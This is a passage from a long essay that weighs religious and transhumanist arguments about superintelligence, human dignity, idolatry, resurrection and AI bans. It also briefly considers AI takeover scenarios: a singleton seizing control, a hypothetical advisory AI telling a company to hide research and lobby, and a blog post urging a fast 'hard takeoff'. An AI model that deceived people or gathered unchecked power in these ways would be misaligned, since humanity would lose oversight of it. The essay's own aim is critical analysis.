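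Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, rejects Leo's whole account of what a person is. Her essay on the encyclical is titled "Are we defending a corpse?" *Who or what is a person?* (2026) quotes a passage in which she argues that the problem lies in the philosophical and theological categories Christians use to define a person, not in AI. She describes these categories as "so rigid, so fixed" that they are breaking down under the pressure.

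Peters explains that Delio would replace them with what she calls the ultrahuman. She follows Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist, who hoped that technology "taken up by love" could carry people to a further stage of evolution. The result would be "not a cleverer species but a deeper one", with more love, more justice and more care for the whole. Peters thinks this should comfort Leo, because the ultrahuman would carry human dignity forward and leave nobody behind. He adds that AI alone could never produce it.

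Delio's hope is closer to Pope Leo's than her title suggests, since both expect people to surpass themselves through love. Her charge of rigidity fits him badly, because he writes that people are not confined by the boundaries of their own nature. Even if human nature is changing, it does not follow that human dignity is out of date. Biologists can trace how the species changed over 300,000 years, but few people would conclude from this that those born earlier were worth less than people born today.

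### Two meanings of dignity

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "dignity". Leo and most Christians mean inherent dignity, a worth that every human being has simply by being human. Peters uses the German word *Menschenwürde* for it and calls it the basis of Western commitments to equality and human rights. Bostrom distinguished this from "dignity as a quality" in a 2008 essay for the US President's Council on Bioethics, meaning a kind of excellence that some people have and others lack, such as the composure of a prisoner who refuses to beg.

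| | Inherent dignity | Dignity as a quality |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Every human being | Anyone, and perhaps anything, with the relevant excellence |
| Can one have more of it than another? | No | Yes |
| Could technology increase it? | No | In principle |
| What would a superior mind do to human standing? | Nothing | It might rank above people |

Leo's warning applies most directly to people who replace the first meaning with the second. If rights depended on excellence, a superintelligence could claim more rights than any human, and a person with dementia could claim fewer than a healthy person.

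Peters accuses both Bostrom and Sanz de la Fuente of rejecting inherent dignity. His evidence against Bostrom is a passage in which Bostrom wonders whether dignity as a quality would still have a role in a technological utopia. Peters takes this to mean that utopians would no longer need inherent dignity to protect anyone's rights, and then asks his readers, "Did I get that right?" The passage does not support his reading, because Bostrom asks only whether dignity as a quality would become pointless. That is a reasonable question, since nobody can show composure under hardship in a world without hardship. Someone could answer yes and still believe that every inhabitant of utopia has inherent worth.

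The accusation against Sanz de la Fuente is not quite fair either. She proposes giving AI "a sort of dignity", but says this is clearly not the dignity that people ascribe to humans. She borrows Bostrom's notion of recognition respect, which means taking some feature of a thing into account when deciding what to do. A sailor respects the sea in this way without admiring it or thinking it has rights. She argues that if programmers gave the same respect to an AI's ability to learn, they would be more careful about what they taught it.

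That is sensible advice, but "dignity" is a misleading name for it. She compares her proposal to how people gave animals moral value when they began to take animal suffering seriously. But animals do suffer, whereas she would extend respect to AI for the sake of its effect on programmers and users. Calling this dignity could encourage the confusion that worries Peters, in which people begin to think of human worth as one quality among many.

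Peters is more persuasive on the risk than on his opponents' theories. He concedes that later thought may be superseding the metaphysics behind inherent dignity, but he refuses to give up the idea "unless and until" the future assures him that individual persons will not get lost in a contest between beings of different quality. Whatever its metaphysical basis, belief in inherent dignity protects people who cannot protect themselves, and a society that discarded it on a hopeful guess might not be able to restore it.

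Peters has long had low hopes for posthumans. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love*, he argued that agape, not rational intelligence, shows people how to be truly human. He called the vision of a posthuman superintelligence unrealistic, though he thought people should be grateful for any benefits from the research. By the time of the debate, he found it "realistic to speculate" about such beings. This change does not weaken his argument about love, which never depended on how intelligent machines might become.

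### If dignity comes from God

Christians who believe in inherent dignity have no reason to fear that a superior mind would make them *worth* less. A superintelligence would lower humanity's standing if human worth came from intelligence, but not if it comes from God. Leo says as much when he writes that no machine can ever replace the splendour of humanity. Believers contradict themselves if they say both that dignity doesn't depend on ability and that a more able machine would diminish it, so Mercer's argument succeeds as an internal rebuttal on this point.

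But people can keep their dignity and still suffer terribly. Slaves had as much inherent dignity as their owners, which is why owning them was wrong, but that dignity did not protect them from being whipped. A superintelligence might not recognise human dignity, or might recognise it and not care. So believing that dignity comes from God does not protect people from a hostile machine, or from a government that uses an obedient one to rank its citizens. If anything, the belief makes the danger more serious, because no benefit to others could cancel the worth of each person harmed. This is a strong argument for placing conditions on building advanced AI. It loses its force when the machine is safe and people use it well, a case that an argument for permanent renunciation must also cover.

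Inherent dignity does permanently rule out trying to replace humanity with something better. Someone who considered dignity only as a quality might argue that a world of wise and splendid posthumans would be better than this one, and that the exchange was worth making. Leo can answer that nobody may exchange people for something else, however splendid the replacement. His answer applies to any plan in which superintelligence succeeds the human race, but not to a superintelligence that works alongside people or serves them, so Mercer, who wants humans and posthumans to coexist, can accept it.

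A further Catholic argument from dignity, which none of these writers develops, comes closer to ruling out superintelligence permanently. The Catholic Church teaches that in vitro fertilisation is wrong, partly because it gives technicians power over the origin of a human person. It also teaches that a child conceived this way has the same dignity as any other. The objection rests on that dignity, since a person should not begin life as a product. If a superintelligence would be a person, the same reasoning seems to forbid making it, even if it were safe and its makers meant to treat it kindly, because engineers would have designed its character, tested it, and discarded the earlier versions that disappointed them.

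Most Protestants and Latter-day Saints do not accept the teaching about fertilisation, so the argument will not persuade them. Mercer might also say that God can create a person through engineers as well as parents. But parents do not choose their child's desires, and they are not allowed to destroy the child and try again.

The argument also depends on the machine being a person, and Leo denies that AI is one. If it has no conscience, feelings or experiences, nobody wrongs it by designing it, testing it or switching it off. So Catholics who share Leo's view of machines cannot use this argument for permanent renunciation. The argument is a much bigger problem for those who share Mercer's openness to machine persons. The being they hope to welcome may be one that nobody had the right to manufacture, and they could reasonably decide to build only machines they are confident are not persons.

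## Babel, idolatry and salvation by technology

Some religious objections to superintelligence concern God more than human beings. Critics say that its builders would repeat the sin of Babel, that people would worship what they had built, and that they would expect it to save them from death, which only God can do. Each objection could apply to the machine itself or to its builders' attitude, but only an objection to the machine supports renouncing it permanently. If building a superintelligence is wrong because its builders are proud, humbler people could build the same machine without doing wrong.

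### What went wrong at Babel

Genesis 11 tells the story of Babel in nine verses. Everyone on earth speaks one language. People settle on a plain in Shinar, learn to bake bricks, and plan a city with a tower that reaches the heavens. They want to "make a name" for themselves and avoid being scattered across the earth. God comes down to look, confuses their language and scatters them anyway, and they stop building the city. God never explains exactly what they did wrong, so readers have had to infer it.

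Opponents of ever building a superintelligence can point to what God says on seeing the tower, that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them". God mentions the builders' power but not their pride. A superintelligence would give people far more power than brickmaking did. If God objects to unlimited human power, good intentions would not make the machine acceptable.

At Babel, God takes away the builders' common language but leaves them their bricks and their skill. Later in the Bible God approves a temple, and the book of Revelation ends with a city coming down from heaven, so neither cities nor grand buildings can be wrong in themselves. If people ought never to recover the power that a common language gave them, they should not learn foreign languages or use translation software. An objector could reply that translation restores only a little of that power, whereas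 superintelligence would restore nearly all of it. The objector would then have to explain how much is too much, and Genesis 11 doesn't set a limit.

Sermons usually explain the sin at Babel as pride, because the builders wanted to make a name for themselves. But pride is a fault in the builder, and people can be proud of building good things. According to tradition, the clergy of Seville resolved in 1401 to build a cathedral so large that anyone who saw it finished would think them mad. A Christian can disapprove of that boast and still worship in the cathedral. A researcher could also set out to build a mind greater than every human mind reluctantly and anonymously, in the hope of curing a disease, though it may be hard to imagine anyone doing so without some pride.

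Other readers fault the builders for wanting to stay together under one power when God had told humans in Genesis 1 to fill the earth. The first-century Jewish historian Josephus blamed the tyrant Nimrod, who wanted people to depend on him instead of God. In a later Jewish legend, the builders wept when a brick fell from the tower but took no notice when a worker did. The Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit Gong seems to have meant something similar when he warned of a modern Babel.

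If this was the fault, the story counts against any superintelligence that would put the whole world under a single authority, even a safe one with humble owners. The objection would not apply to several systems under different owners, or to one that only helped chemists design drugs. It is awkward for Lincoln Cannon, who wants humans and AI to merge under a shared purpose. He could answer that he wants people to join freely and to keep power widely spread. But Genesis does not say that anyone forced the builders of Babel either. They encouraged one another.

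The charge of "playing God" is just as ambiguous. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026) reports Samuel's warning that AI has revived an ancient human urge to play God. That warning is about people's motives. If he is also right that AI cannot become conscious as humans are, engineers who hope to create a conscious being will fail, so he can criticise them only for hoping to create one.

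"Playing God" can also mean doing something that only God is entitled to do, but the critic has to name the act. One candidate is creating from nothing, which no engineer does. Another is deciding who lives and who dies. Doctors come close to that when two patients need the only ventilator, and a superintelligence need not do it at all.

### Idols and false messiahs

Critics of transhumanism fear that people will give up real goods for a redemption by AI that never comes, as followers of false messiahs have done. In 1665 and 1666, many Jews in Europe and the Ottoman Empire believed that Sabbatai Zevi was the messiah, and some sold their property to be ready to follow him. He converted to Islam when the sultan's court threatened him with death.

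Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, the Jewish philosopher who took part in Ted Peters's debates, has warned of such false messianism for years. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026), she calls transhumanism a programme for the "planned obsolescence" of humanity and AI its major accomplishment. She expects AI to produce enhanced humans first and then human-machine hybrids, which will eventually make biological humans obsolete. She admits that AI has done some good in medicine but blames it for a new class of oligarchs, mass surveillance, lost jobs, loneliness, and young people who are less able to think for themselves.

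Tirosh-Samuelson wants governments to regulate AI carefully and to tax technology companies, using the money to compensate people who lost their livelihoods and those whose work the companies used to train their models. These remedies are mild for a charge of idolatry, given that Moses burned the golden calf and ground it to powder. They make more sense if the idols she has in mind are the makers of AI, whom she says people venerate. She writes that "they are not gods" and will die like everyone else.

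Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher and theologian, replied that she conflates AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism. He noted that a system that helps doctors diagnose cancer is not a step toward replacing humanity, and that an implant that lets a paralysed person move is a treatment. He also thought her story of destruction was almost as deterministic as the transhumanists' story of progress. His distinction between kinds of technology is sound, and it removes most of her case against AI as such. The charge of determinism goes too far, because she proposes regulation and so presumably does not think the technology is unstoppable.

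Noreen Herzfeld's 2024 chapter on the future of AI is subtitled "Savior or Apocalypse?", and both words come from Christian teaching about the end of history. A believer who is certain that AI will either save or end the world has put a machine in God's place, because Christians think that God decides how history ends. It is not idolatrous to fear an accident and take precautions against it, since that doesn't require believing that AI governs history.

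Pope Leo's encyclical also treats false salvation as a matter of outlook, so two people could own the same machine and only one of them look to it for false salvation. In a passage that Peters quotes, Leo contrasts using technology within a human-centred vision with an outlook that "promises a purely technical form of salvation".

In the book of Numbers, God tells Moses to make a bronze snake and put it on a pole, and Israelites with snakebites recover when they look at it. Centuries later, according to 2 Kings, people were burning incense to the snake, so King Hezekiah broke it in pieces. The snake itself had not changed, but it had become an idol because people worshipped it.

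A critic could reply that Hezekiah was still right to destroy the bronze serpent, because people were worshipping it. If people were certain to worship a superintelligence, that might be a reason never to build even a safe one. The risk of worship is probably greater than it was with ancient idols. Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths but cannot speak, whereas a superintelligence would answer questions, usually correctly, and might heal the sick.

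In *Technological Salvation?* (2025), the second part of a series on his Substack, Peters quotes the Reformation theologian John Calvin's remark that human nature is "a perpetual factory of idols". If Calvin was right, some people surely would worship a superintelligence. But people would still make idols if no one built it, and the same people might worship money or their nation instead. A critic who opposes building it on grounds of idolatry would have to show that people would unavoidably worship it and that this would be worse than the idolatry it displaced, which is a prediction about human behaviour that no Christian doctrine guarantees.

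### Peters on salvation and love

Peters rejects technological salvation but not technology. He takes the phrase "the ideology of technological salvation" from the physicist Adam Becker, who uses it for the belief that a well-behaved AI would remove every threat to humanity. Becker, whose argument is not religious, replies that climate change, inequality and the danger of nuclear war are mainly political problems that people must solve by persuading one another and treating one another fairly. Peters thinks Becker has noticed what theologians call sin. He adds a similar argument from Langdon Gilkey, who blamed the threat to humanity on human greed that technology magnifies, rather than on technology itself.

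The fourth part of the series, *Technological Salvation?*, sets out the dispute as a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis. The thesis is that powerful AI will bring utopia and transhumanism will bring immortality. The antithesis is that this hope is idolatrous and that believers should return to the biblical promises of grace. The synthesis is that human creativity is God's gift and that humans, as created co-creators, should use technology for God's purposes. AI can then be a tool of Christian ministry.

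Peters therefore still accepts Hefner's premise that people create with God, but denies that anything they create can save them. A woman can thank God for her surgeon's skill and let him repair her heart without expecting him to forgive her sins. Likewise, a believer can accept co-creation without expecting AI to save anybody.

Peters's thesis combines two hopes that deserve different treatment. He illustrates it with a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who imagined AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. Peters then adds the transhumanist hope of living forever, perhaps by uploading one's mind to a computer. The charge of idolatry fits this second hope much better than the first. Amodei's forecast may be too optimistic, but a Christian can hope for an end to malaria without hoping for salvation from a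 machine.

In his article on agape, Peters argued that if rationality defines humanity, a more rational machine would seem to have more of what makes humans special, and people might reasonably look up to it. He concluded that theologians must either stop defining humanity by its reason or discredit the faith in a superintelligent future. He tried to do both, defining humanity by love instead and warning that the vision of a posthuman superintelligence could lead to the kind of tragedy that follows a false messiah.

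His first answer is stronger because it does not depend on what engineers achieve. The apostle Paul wrote that someone who understood all mysteries but had no love would be nothing. If Paul was right, a machine that could explain all of physics would not deserve anyone's devotion unless it also loved, and a poor, uneducated person who loved her neighbours would be a better guide to life than a machine without love.

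That is an excellent reason not to worship a superintelligence, but it doesn't count against building one. Patients would be foolish to refuse dialysis because the machine does not love them. Intelligence also helps people care for those they love. A father who adores his daughter may still kill her by misreading the label on her medicine, so he ought to want a more reliable adviser if he could have one.

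### Whether resurrection is a gift or a task

The New Testament promises that God will raise the dead in imperishable bodies. Many Christians think transhumanists are trying to take this gift for themselves. Nathan Mladin of Theos, a British religious think tank, is quoted by Peters as writing that the transhuman body is "a human project to be completed", whereas Christians look forward to receiving theirs. An article from the Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood, an American evangelical group, likewise says that Christ's resurrection, not human effort, defeats death (CBMW (2025)). Theologians often call the mistake Pelagian, after Pelagius, a fifth-century teacher whom the church condemned for holding that people could obey God without the special help of grace.

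Michael Horton, a Reformed (Calvinist) theologian, develops the charge more fully in *AI* (2026), where he accuses transhumanists of abandoning the distinction between Creator and creature. He thinks many of them treat the universe itself as divine and expect human minds to become all-powerful within it. He compares them to the ancient Gnostics, who believed that a lesser god had trapped sparks of divinity in human bodies and that secret knowledge could free them. Christianity teaches that the basic human problem is sin, which requires redemption, but Horton says transhumanists see the body as the problem and better information as the remedy. He concludes that they want to be saved from the body, while Christians hope that the body itself will be saved.

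He quotes plenty of evidence, including the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan's hope that human intelligence will one day control "the very quarks" of the universe, but his examples are mostly secular. *From San Junipero to Eternity?* points out that the Christian Transhumanist Association affirms the renewal of the body and has no place for a future without flesh. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *The Infinite Resurrection* summarises a talk in which Micah Redding likewise argues that belief in resurrection shows the goodness of physical things. Latter-day Saints are even further from Gnosticism, since they believe that God has a body.

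Critics of uploading have a similar problem, because their argument applies to only one use of computers. Religion Unplugged's *Why Christian Transhumanism Is Neither Christian Nor Human* objects that an uploaded mind would be a copy, and that the original person would still be dead. Anyone who believes in bodily resurrection has good reason to agree, but a Christian who accepts this objection can still want a superintelligence to work on Alzheimer's disease.

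Horton's appeal to the Creator-creature distinction applies to Cannon, who denies the distinction, but it does not show that nobody should build a superintelligence. If God and creatures differ in kind, a machine will remain a creature however intelligent it becomes, and so will its owners. Horton recalls the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be "as gods". Eating the fruit could not make them God's equals, but it was still wrong because God had forbidden it. To treat superintelligence as another forbidden fruit, a Reformed critic would need a similar command, and the Bible does not contain one.

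Peter Leithart, another Protestant theologian, accepts more of the transhumanist hope. In *Theistic Transhumanism*, Leithart (2026) agrees that people are bounded creatures and that the transhumanist attempt to escape those bounds is hostile to humanity, but he thinks transhumanism distorts a hope that was originally Christian. In 1486 the Catholic philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that he could shape his own nature, and either sink to the life of the beasts or rise to a divine one. Leithart stresses that Pico regarded this ability as a gift of grace. Adam still has to choose, so Pico saw no contradiction between grace and effort.

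Cannon's answer to the charge of Pelagianism is similar. His *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (2024) defends religious transhumanism against Michael Baggot, a professor of bioethics in Rome, who argued that transhumanists borrow their hopes from Christian orthodoxy and from its heresies. In January 2026 Cannon responded to Pope Leo, who had asked in St Peter's Square a few weeks earlier whether science could really defeat death, and whether it could guarantee that a life without death would be happy. Leo also described death as a part of life and the passage to eternal life, and followed Francis of Assisi in calling it "sister".

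In *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death*, Cannon replies that "we are at war with death". He makes four main points:

- Jesus told his disciples to raise the dead, so Christians should trust that they may gain some power over death.
- God presumably knows how to defeat death, and God's children may be able to learn it.
- Faith without works is dead, so people who believe in resurrection should work toward it.
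- Technology extends human works, and the grace of God makes those works possible, so using it does not replace grace.

He concedes to Leo that science cannot guarantee happiness and that people can use technology for great evil. He also allows that some suffering is worse than death, and that death can therefore serve a purpose for a time.

Cannon has the better argument on whether death is an enemy, even on Catholic premises. Paul called death the last enemy. Comment's *Don't Die?* (2026) points out that the Wisdom of Solomon, a book in Catholic Bibles, teaches that God did not make death. Leo can reply that Christ has turned an enemy into a passage to eternal life, which is how most Christians understand a good death. Both views can be true, and Catholics act on both when they pray for a peaceful death and build hospitals.

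Cannon's case that people should bring about the resurrection is weaker. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus gives the command to raise the dead to twelve disciples on a particular mission, and he immediately reminds them that they received their power freely. The people whom Jesus and his followers brought back to life presumably died again later, so raising them was not the resurrection to immortality that Paul describes. Paul ends his account of that resurrection by thanking God for giving people the victory. The appeal to faith and works does not show that people should bring about the resurrection, because Christians also have faith that Christ will return, and few of them think they are responsible for making that happen.

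His fourth point is more successful, though how successful depends on the reader's tradition. Catholics believe that people cooperate with grace, so they can accept that God may work through medicine and engineering. Reformed Christians deny that anyone cooperates in earning God's forgiveness, but they accept that God heals through doctors. The Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Reformed belief, says that God ordinarily "maketh use of means" but is free to act without them. A Reformed Christian can therefore regard a cure that a superintelligence discovered as one of God's means and still insist that only God will raise the dead.

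The Christian Transhumanist Association's leaders come close to this position. In the association's *Christ and Transhumanism*, they describe technology as a way of loving one's neighbours and pushing back the curse of death "while we await the resurrection", and they call Christ the source of human creativity, not its competitor. Redding's talk goes a little further and presents resurrection as a process that began with Jesus and continues through his followers. Neither claim requires anyone to manufacture an immortal body.

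The objection from grace is therefore about what people expect from a machine. A superintelligence that cured every disease would take nothing from God, because people it kept alive for a thousand years would still need forgiveness and, after an accident or at the end of the world, resurrection or transformation. Believers would be wrong to stop hoping for these things from God. They could make the same mistake with ordinary medicine, but few Christians reject medicine for that reason.

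If resurrection is a human task, however, people might have a religious duty to build superintelligence, which Redding's argument from healing could not establish. Nikolai Fedorov, the Russian thinker who wanted science to raise the dead, called this humanity's "common task". Comment describes him as a strict Orthodox believer who thought that Christ's resurrection had restored the human ability to re-create Eden. He expected people to rebuild the dead atom by atom. Rebuilding a potter who died in Babylon 3,000 years ago would require information that no ordinary tool could recover, and perhaps only a superintelligence could find it.

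But this duty assumes that God wants people to do the work and that enough traces of the dead survive, and most Christians do not share these beliefs. *From San Junipero to Eternity?* expresses the more usual Christian view, that the new creation will be radically new and will not simply grow out of history. Even someone who agreed with Fedorov would have reason to wait for a safer machine, because the dead could still be raised later, whereas a dangerous machine that killed everybody would leave nobody to raise them.

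## Pauses, bans and the fear of concentrated power

Delaying advanced AI until it is safer would require someone to stop those who don't want to wait. Several religious transhumanists fear that whoever enforced the delay would be more dangerous than the AI. They worry about any single power over the whole world, whether a government or an AI, and they find warnings against it in Latter-day Saint scripture and the New Testament. They disagree, however, about how fast to build advanced AI.

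### The council in heaven

Lincoln Cannon bases his case on the council in heaven, the Latter-day Saint story that Carl Youngblood used for his advice on educating AI. In the story, before anyone was born, God proposed to send his spirit children to earth, where they would have bodies and be free to choose, and some would choose badly. Christ offered to redeem them and leave the glory to God, while Lucifer offered to redeem everyone in exchange for God's honour. God refused Lucifer's plan because it would have destroyed human agency, the power to choose. Lucifer rebelled, a third of the spirits followed him, and after a war God cast them out without bodies.

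In *The Second War in Heaven*, Cannon reads this story as a policy on intelligence. He gave the talk at a conference on AI in Provo, Utah, on 13 April 2024. The Mormon Transhumanist Association announced the conference recordings in *MTAConf 2024 Archives Now Available* (2024). In his version, several gods preside. They accelerate some spirits by giving them bodies, which bring new abilities and resources. They withhold bodies from spirits who would raise themselves or a leader above everyone else, to decelerate them. The gods trust the spirits they accelerate because each one's freedom depends on the others.

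Cannon then retells the story with AI systems in place of the spirits. Some agree to let humans test them and to receive upgrades only as they prove themselves. A rival that wants to become a singleton promises, "I can upgrade all, none will be lost, so give me your power." Cannon concludes that people have a moral imperative to champion "the decentralized acceleration of intelligence" in both humans and machines.

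The story supports only part of that conclusion. Cannon stresses that the gods reject indiscriminate acceleration as well as indiscriminate deceleration, and that they fight to hold some spirits back. A Latter-day Saint could see this as a precedent for a conditional moratorium, in which no machine gains more power until people have good reason to trust it. The story also includes considerable central authority, since somebody judged between the two plans and expelled the losing side. Cannon would presumably say that the gods are many and act by agreement, but governments can also act by agreement.

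Not every prohibition resembles Lucifer's plan. Latter-day Saints' Articles of Faith commit them to obeying the law, and they don't think a law against making nerve gas destroys anyone's agency. Lucifer wanted to make it impossible for anyone to be lost. A ban on superintelligence would resemble his plan only if its enforcers watched people so closely that nobody could break it.

### Thiel's Antichrist

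Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, draws a similar fear from a different part of the Bible. In autumn 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Tickets cost $200 and the organisers banned phones, according to Michaelson's article in Arc Magazine, but accounts of the lectures soon reached the press.

According to the Washington Post report summarised in RealClearReligion's *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Obsession* (2025), Thiel called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who could bring about global totalitarian rule. He said a modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who campaigns against building superintelligence. Reason (2025) adds that Thiel expects the Antichrist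 to take over the world through a reformed government called Leviathan, after the all-powerful state that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described in 1651.

*EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), sets out Thiel's reasoning: the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Thiel also takes the opposite danger, Armageddon, seriously, and he weighed it against the risk of one-world government in an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Part II*.

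Yudkowsky is an odd example of someone who wants to stop all science, because when he called for a halt to the most powerful AI systems in Time in 2023, he suggested that he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology. But the same essay illustrates Thiel's worry about enforcement better than anything Thunberg has said, because Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

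Thiel told the New York Times that people's "default political solution" to existential risks was one-world governance. Cannon (2025) responded on 1 July, before the lectures, in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*. He doubts that technology has stagnated as much as Thiel thinks, but agrees with him about the danger of a world state. For Cannon, the Antichrist is anything that would raise itself above everyone else, whereas Christ raises others with him as "joint-heirs". Cannon adds that AI could also centralise power, which weakens Thiel's case for speed. He therefore warns against giving up agency for "peace and safety" or for "spectacles" of progress, and calls both temptations of the Antichrist.

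The biblical support is mixed. The word "antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, who uses it for people who deny that Jesus is the Christ. Later readers combined these people with other figures, including the beast in Revelation, which has authority over every nation and controls who may buy and sell. The beast gives Christians a reason to fear a world state. Thiel's phrase "peace and safety" comes from 1 Thessalonians 5, where Paul warns of sudden destruction for people who feel secure. A preacher could use that passage just as well against an AI company that assures the public its next model is harmless.

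### From a ban to a world state

Neither Cannon nor Thiel sets out a formal argument against banning superintelligence, but they share most of the following:

1. As long as superintelligence is possible, somebody will want to build it.
2. A permanent ban will therefore work only if someone enforces it everywhere and forever.
3. Only an authority more powerful than every national government could do that.
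4. Nobody could restrain or remove such an authority.
5. An authority that nobody can restrain is more dangerous than superintelligence.
6. Nobody should therefore impose a permanent ban.

This argument challenges Christians who oppose superintelligence on the grounds that sinful people cannot be trusted with so much power. The people enforcing a ban would be sinners too, so these critics need to explain why sin would not corrupt them as well. The Bible warns about the power of rulers in 1 Samuel 8, where the Israelites ask for a king to fight their battles and Samuel tells them that the king will take their sons, their fields and a tenth of their grain.

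The fifth step is the hardest to defend. Tyrannies run by humans have often fallen, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. A world state might last longer, since it would have no foreign rivals, but one with a superintelligence would probably last longer still. If the superintelligence killed everyone, recovery would be impossible. Cannon said in his talk that some futures could be worse than death, and permanent slavery might be one, but it could result from building a superintelligence as well as from banning it.

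The conclusion is also about policy, whereas permanent renunciation is a moral claim. Most Christians believe adultery is always wrong, but hardly any want a world police force to prevent it. Paul Kingsnorth never expected a general halt to AI, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind.

### Disagreement over speed

Some of Cannon's colleagues are more worried about AI than he is. Evan Hadfield, who spoke at the same 2024 conference, argued that advanced AI threatens human flourishing and has existed since 1844. That year, about 150 days after Joseph Smith preached on the nature of God and intelligence, the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which made it easier to form a corporation. Hadfield's *Collective Intelligence vs. Artificial Intelligence* defines AI as any system that makes its own decisions, learns, processes a lot of information, pursues goals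 and acts on the world. By that definition a large company is an AI, and he thinks it fails every test that safety researchers set for machines, because its goal is profit, its reasoning is obscure even to its executives, and competition pushes it to cut corners.

Hadfield illustrates this with Exxon, which studied climate change in the 1970s and also tried to compete with IBM in office equipment. He imagines that its engineers had secretly built a superintelligence that could only give advice, and had asked it how to maximise profit. It might have told them to hide the research, shape public opinion and lobby for friendly laws. He asks whether the world would then look much different from today's.

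Some of Hadfield's evidence is wrong. Parliament did not grant companies general limited liability until 1855, and few climate scientists would agree that past emissions alone have locked in four degrees of warming. His definition is also broad enough to cover armies and perhaps local councils. The comparison is still useful because it shows how an AI could do great harm through willing employees without controlling any machinery. Hadfield wants democratic movements to bring AI under law, as unions and suffrage campaigners did with earlier institutions, but he does not ask for a ban. He quotes Joseph Smith's teaching that God instituted laws so that less intelligent spirits could advance.

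In August 2026, Cannon was concerned about who would write such laws. In *The Vanguardism Trap*, Cannon (2026) criticises the rationalists, a loose community of people who try to reason more clearly and who often worry about AI. He says many of them want to centralise control of AI in the name of safety. He compares this to Lenin's vanguard, a trained elite that claimed the right to overrule everyone else, and to the misuse of priesthood authority in his own tradition. Following the philosopher John Dewey, he argues that democracy exists mainly to form values and decide what to do with facts, and that experts cannot do this for other people.

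That is a good reply to anyone who wants a committee of experts to decide the future of AI, but it works poorly against the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes public support one of its conditions. A company that builds a superintelligence without asking the public also overrules the untrained many, and on a larger scale than Lenin did.

*As One of Us*, an essay listed on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *artificial intelligence* page, discusses whether an empathetic superintelligence could govern alone for everyone's good if tyranny comes from short-sightedness. It concludes that centralised power would still carry a high risk. Most Christians believe that one perfectly good ruler already governs the universe, so they can object to giving a created being that position, but not to a single ruler as such. Cannon can object to both, because he thinks that the only God worthy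 of worship is a community of Gods.

A blog that promotes James McLean Ledford's "Original Christian Transhumanism" published the opposite view the day after Pope Leo's encyclical. The unsigned post, *A Rapid Acent to Superintelligence is Humanity’s Safest Harbor* (2026), is one author's opinion and does not represent either association. The author wants a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to one superintelligence aligned with Christ, and compares the transition to walking across hot coals, which people do as fast as possible. In the author's view, the greatest danger is a long period in which rival governments and companies fight with lesser AIs. The post argues that only a superintelligence could regulate other superintelligences, and that a sufficiently intelligent one would discover that domination is a mistake and have a "come-to-Jesus moment". It also warns that people who oppose this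 convergence risk blaspheming the Holy Spirit.

The post recommends building a singleton, which contradicts Cannon on the point he cares about most. It does identify a real weakness in his position, because many powerful AIs under rival owners could start a war. But moving quickly through a dangerous period is sensible only if what follows is safe, and the author supports that assumption with a version of Micah Redding's claim that intelligence is alignment. If that claim is false, no rival could correct the first superintelligence.

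The use of Babel is weaker still. The post equates slow competition between many systems with Babel, and a single superintelligence with Pentecost, when the disciples' listeners each heard them in their own language. But in Genesis the people of Babel were united in one project, and God responded by dividing them.

Other Christians want to speed up some kinds of AI and stop another. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and other evangelicals wrote to President Trump that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. Ted Peters, who co-signed the letter, quotes it in *AI and Public Theology* (Patheos, 2025). The letter already distinguished tools that cure diseases from machines that nobody can control, as Moore later did in a comment on superintelligence. A person can want faster progress on the tools and none on the machines without contradiction. Neither Thiel's picture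 of a Luddite who wants to stop all science nor the hard takeoff fits the signatories.

### Treaties without a world government

Countries could enforce a ban through a treaty, so it would not necessarily require a world government. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. An international body inspects their chemical plants, and by 2023 it had confirmed that they had destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. This body has no army and cannot depose governments. *Plan B for strong AI* (Bess, 2020) outlines several levels of shared governance between countries, starting with closer cooperation between regulators.

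States also break treaties they have joined. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The world survived both violations, but Thiel could reply that it might not survive one violation of a ban on superintelligence, since a single hidden project might give its owner control of everyone else. If so, the ban would need much stricter inspections than the chemical weapons treaty, and governments would have to accept them in their most secret laboratories. That would be a considerable intrusion, though still some way short of a world state.

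Cannon has less reason than Thiel to reject a treaty. In *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, Cannon (2024) calls singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future, but insists he is not proposing anarchy. What he calls formal decentralisation keeps the rule of law and spreads authority, as the American constitution does by dividing power between three branches and between the states and the federal government. He says it must eventually include "formal decentralized regulation". A treaty that many governments enforce together, with none in charge, seems to be an example of such regulation.

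He puts more hope in blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, which lets many computers keep a shared record without a central owner. He admits that fraud and gambling are common, but values it as an experiment in governing without a centre. Bitcoin has not always stayed decentralised, since two groups of miners have at times controlled more than half of the network's computing power. Governments could use a blockchain to record who owns advanced chips, and none of them could secretly alter the record. They would still need inspectors, because a record cannot stop anyone from using the chips.

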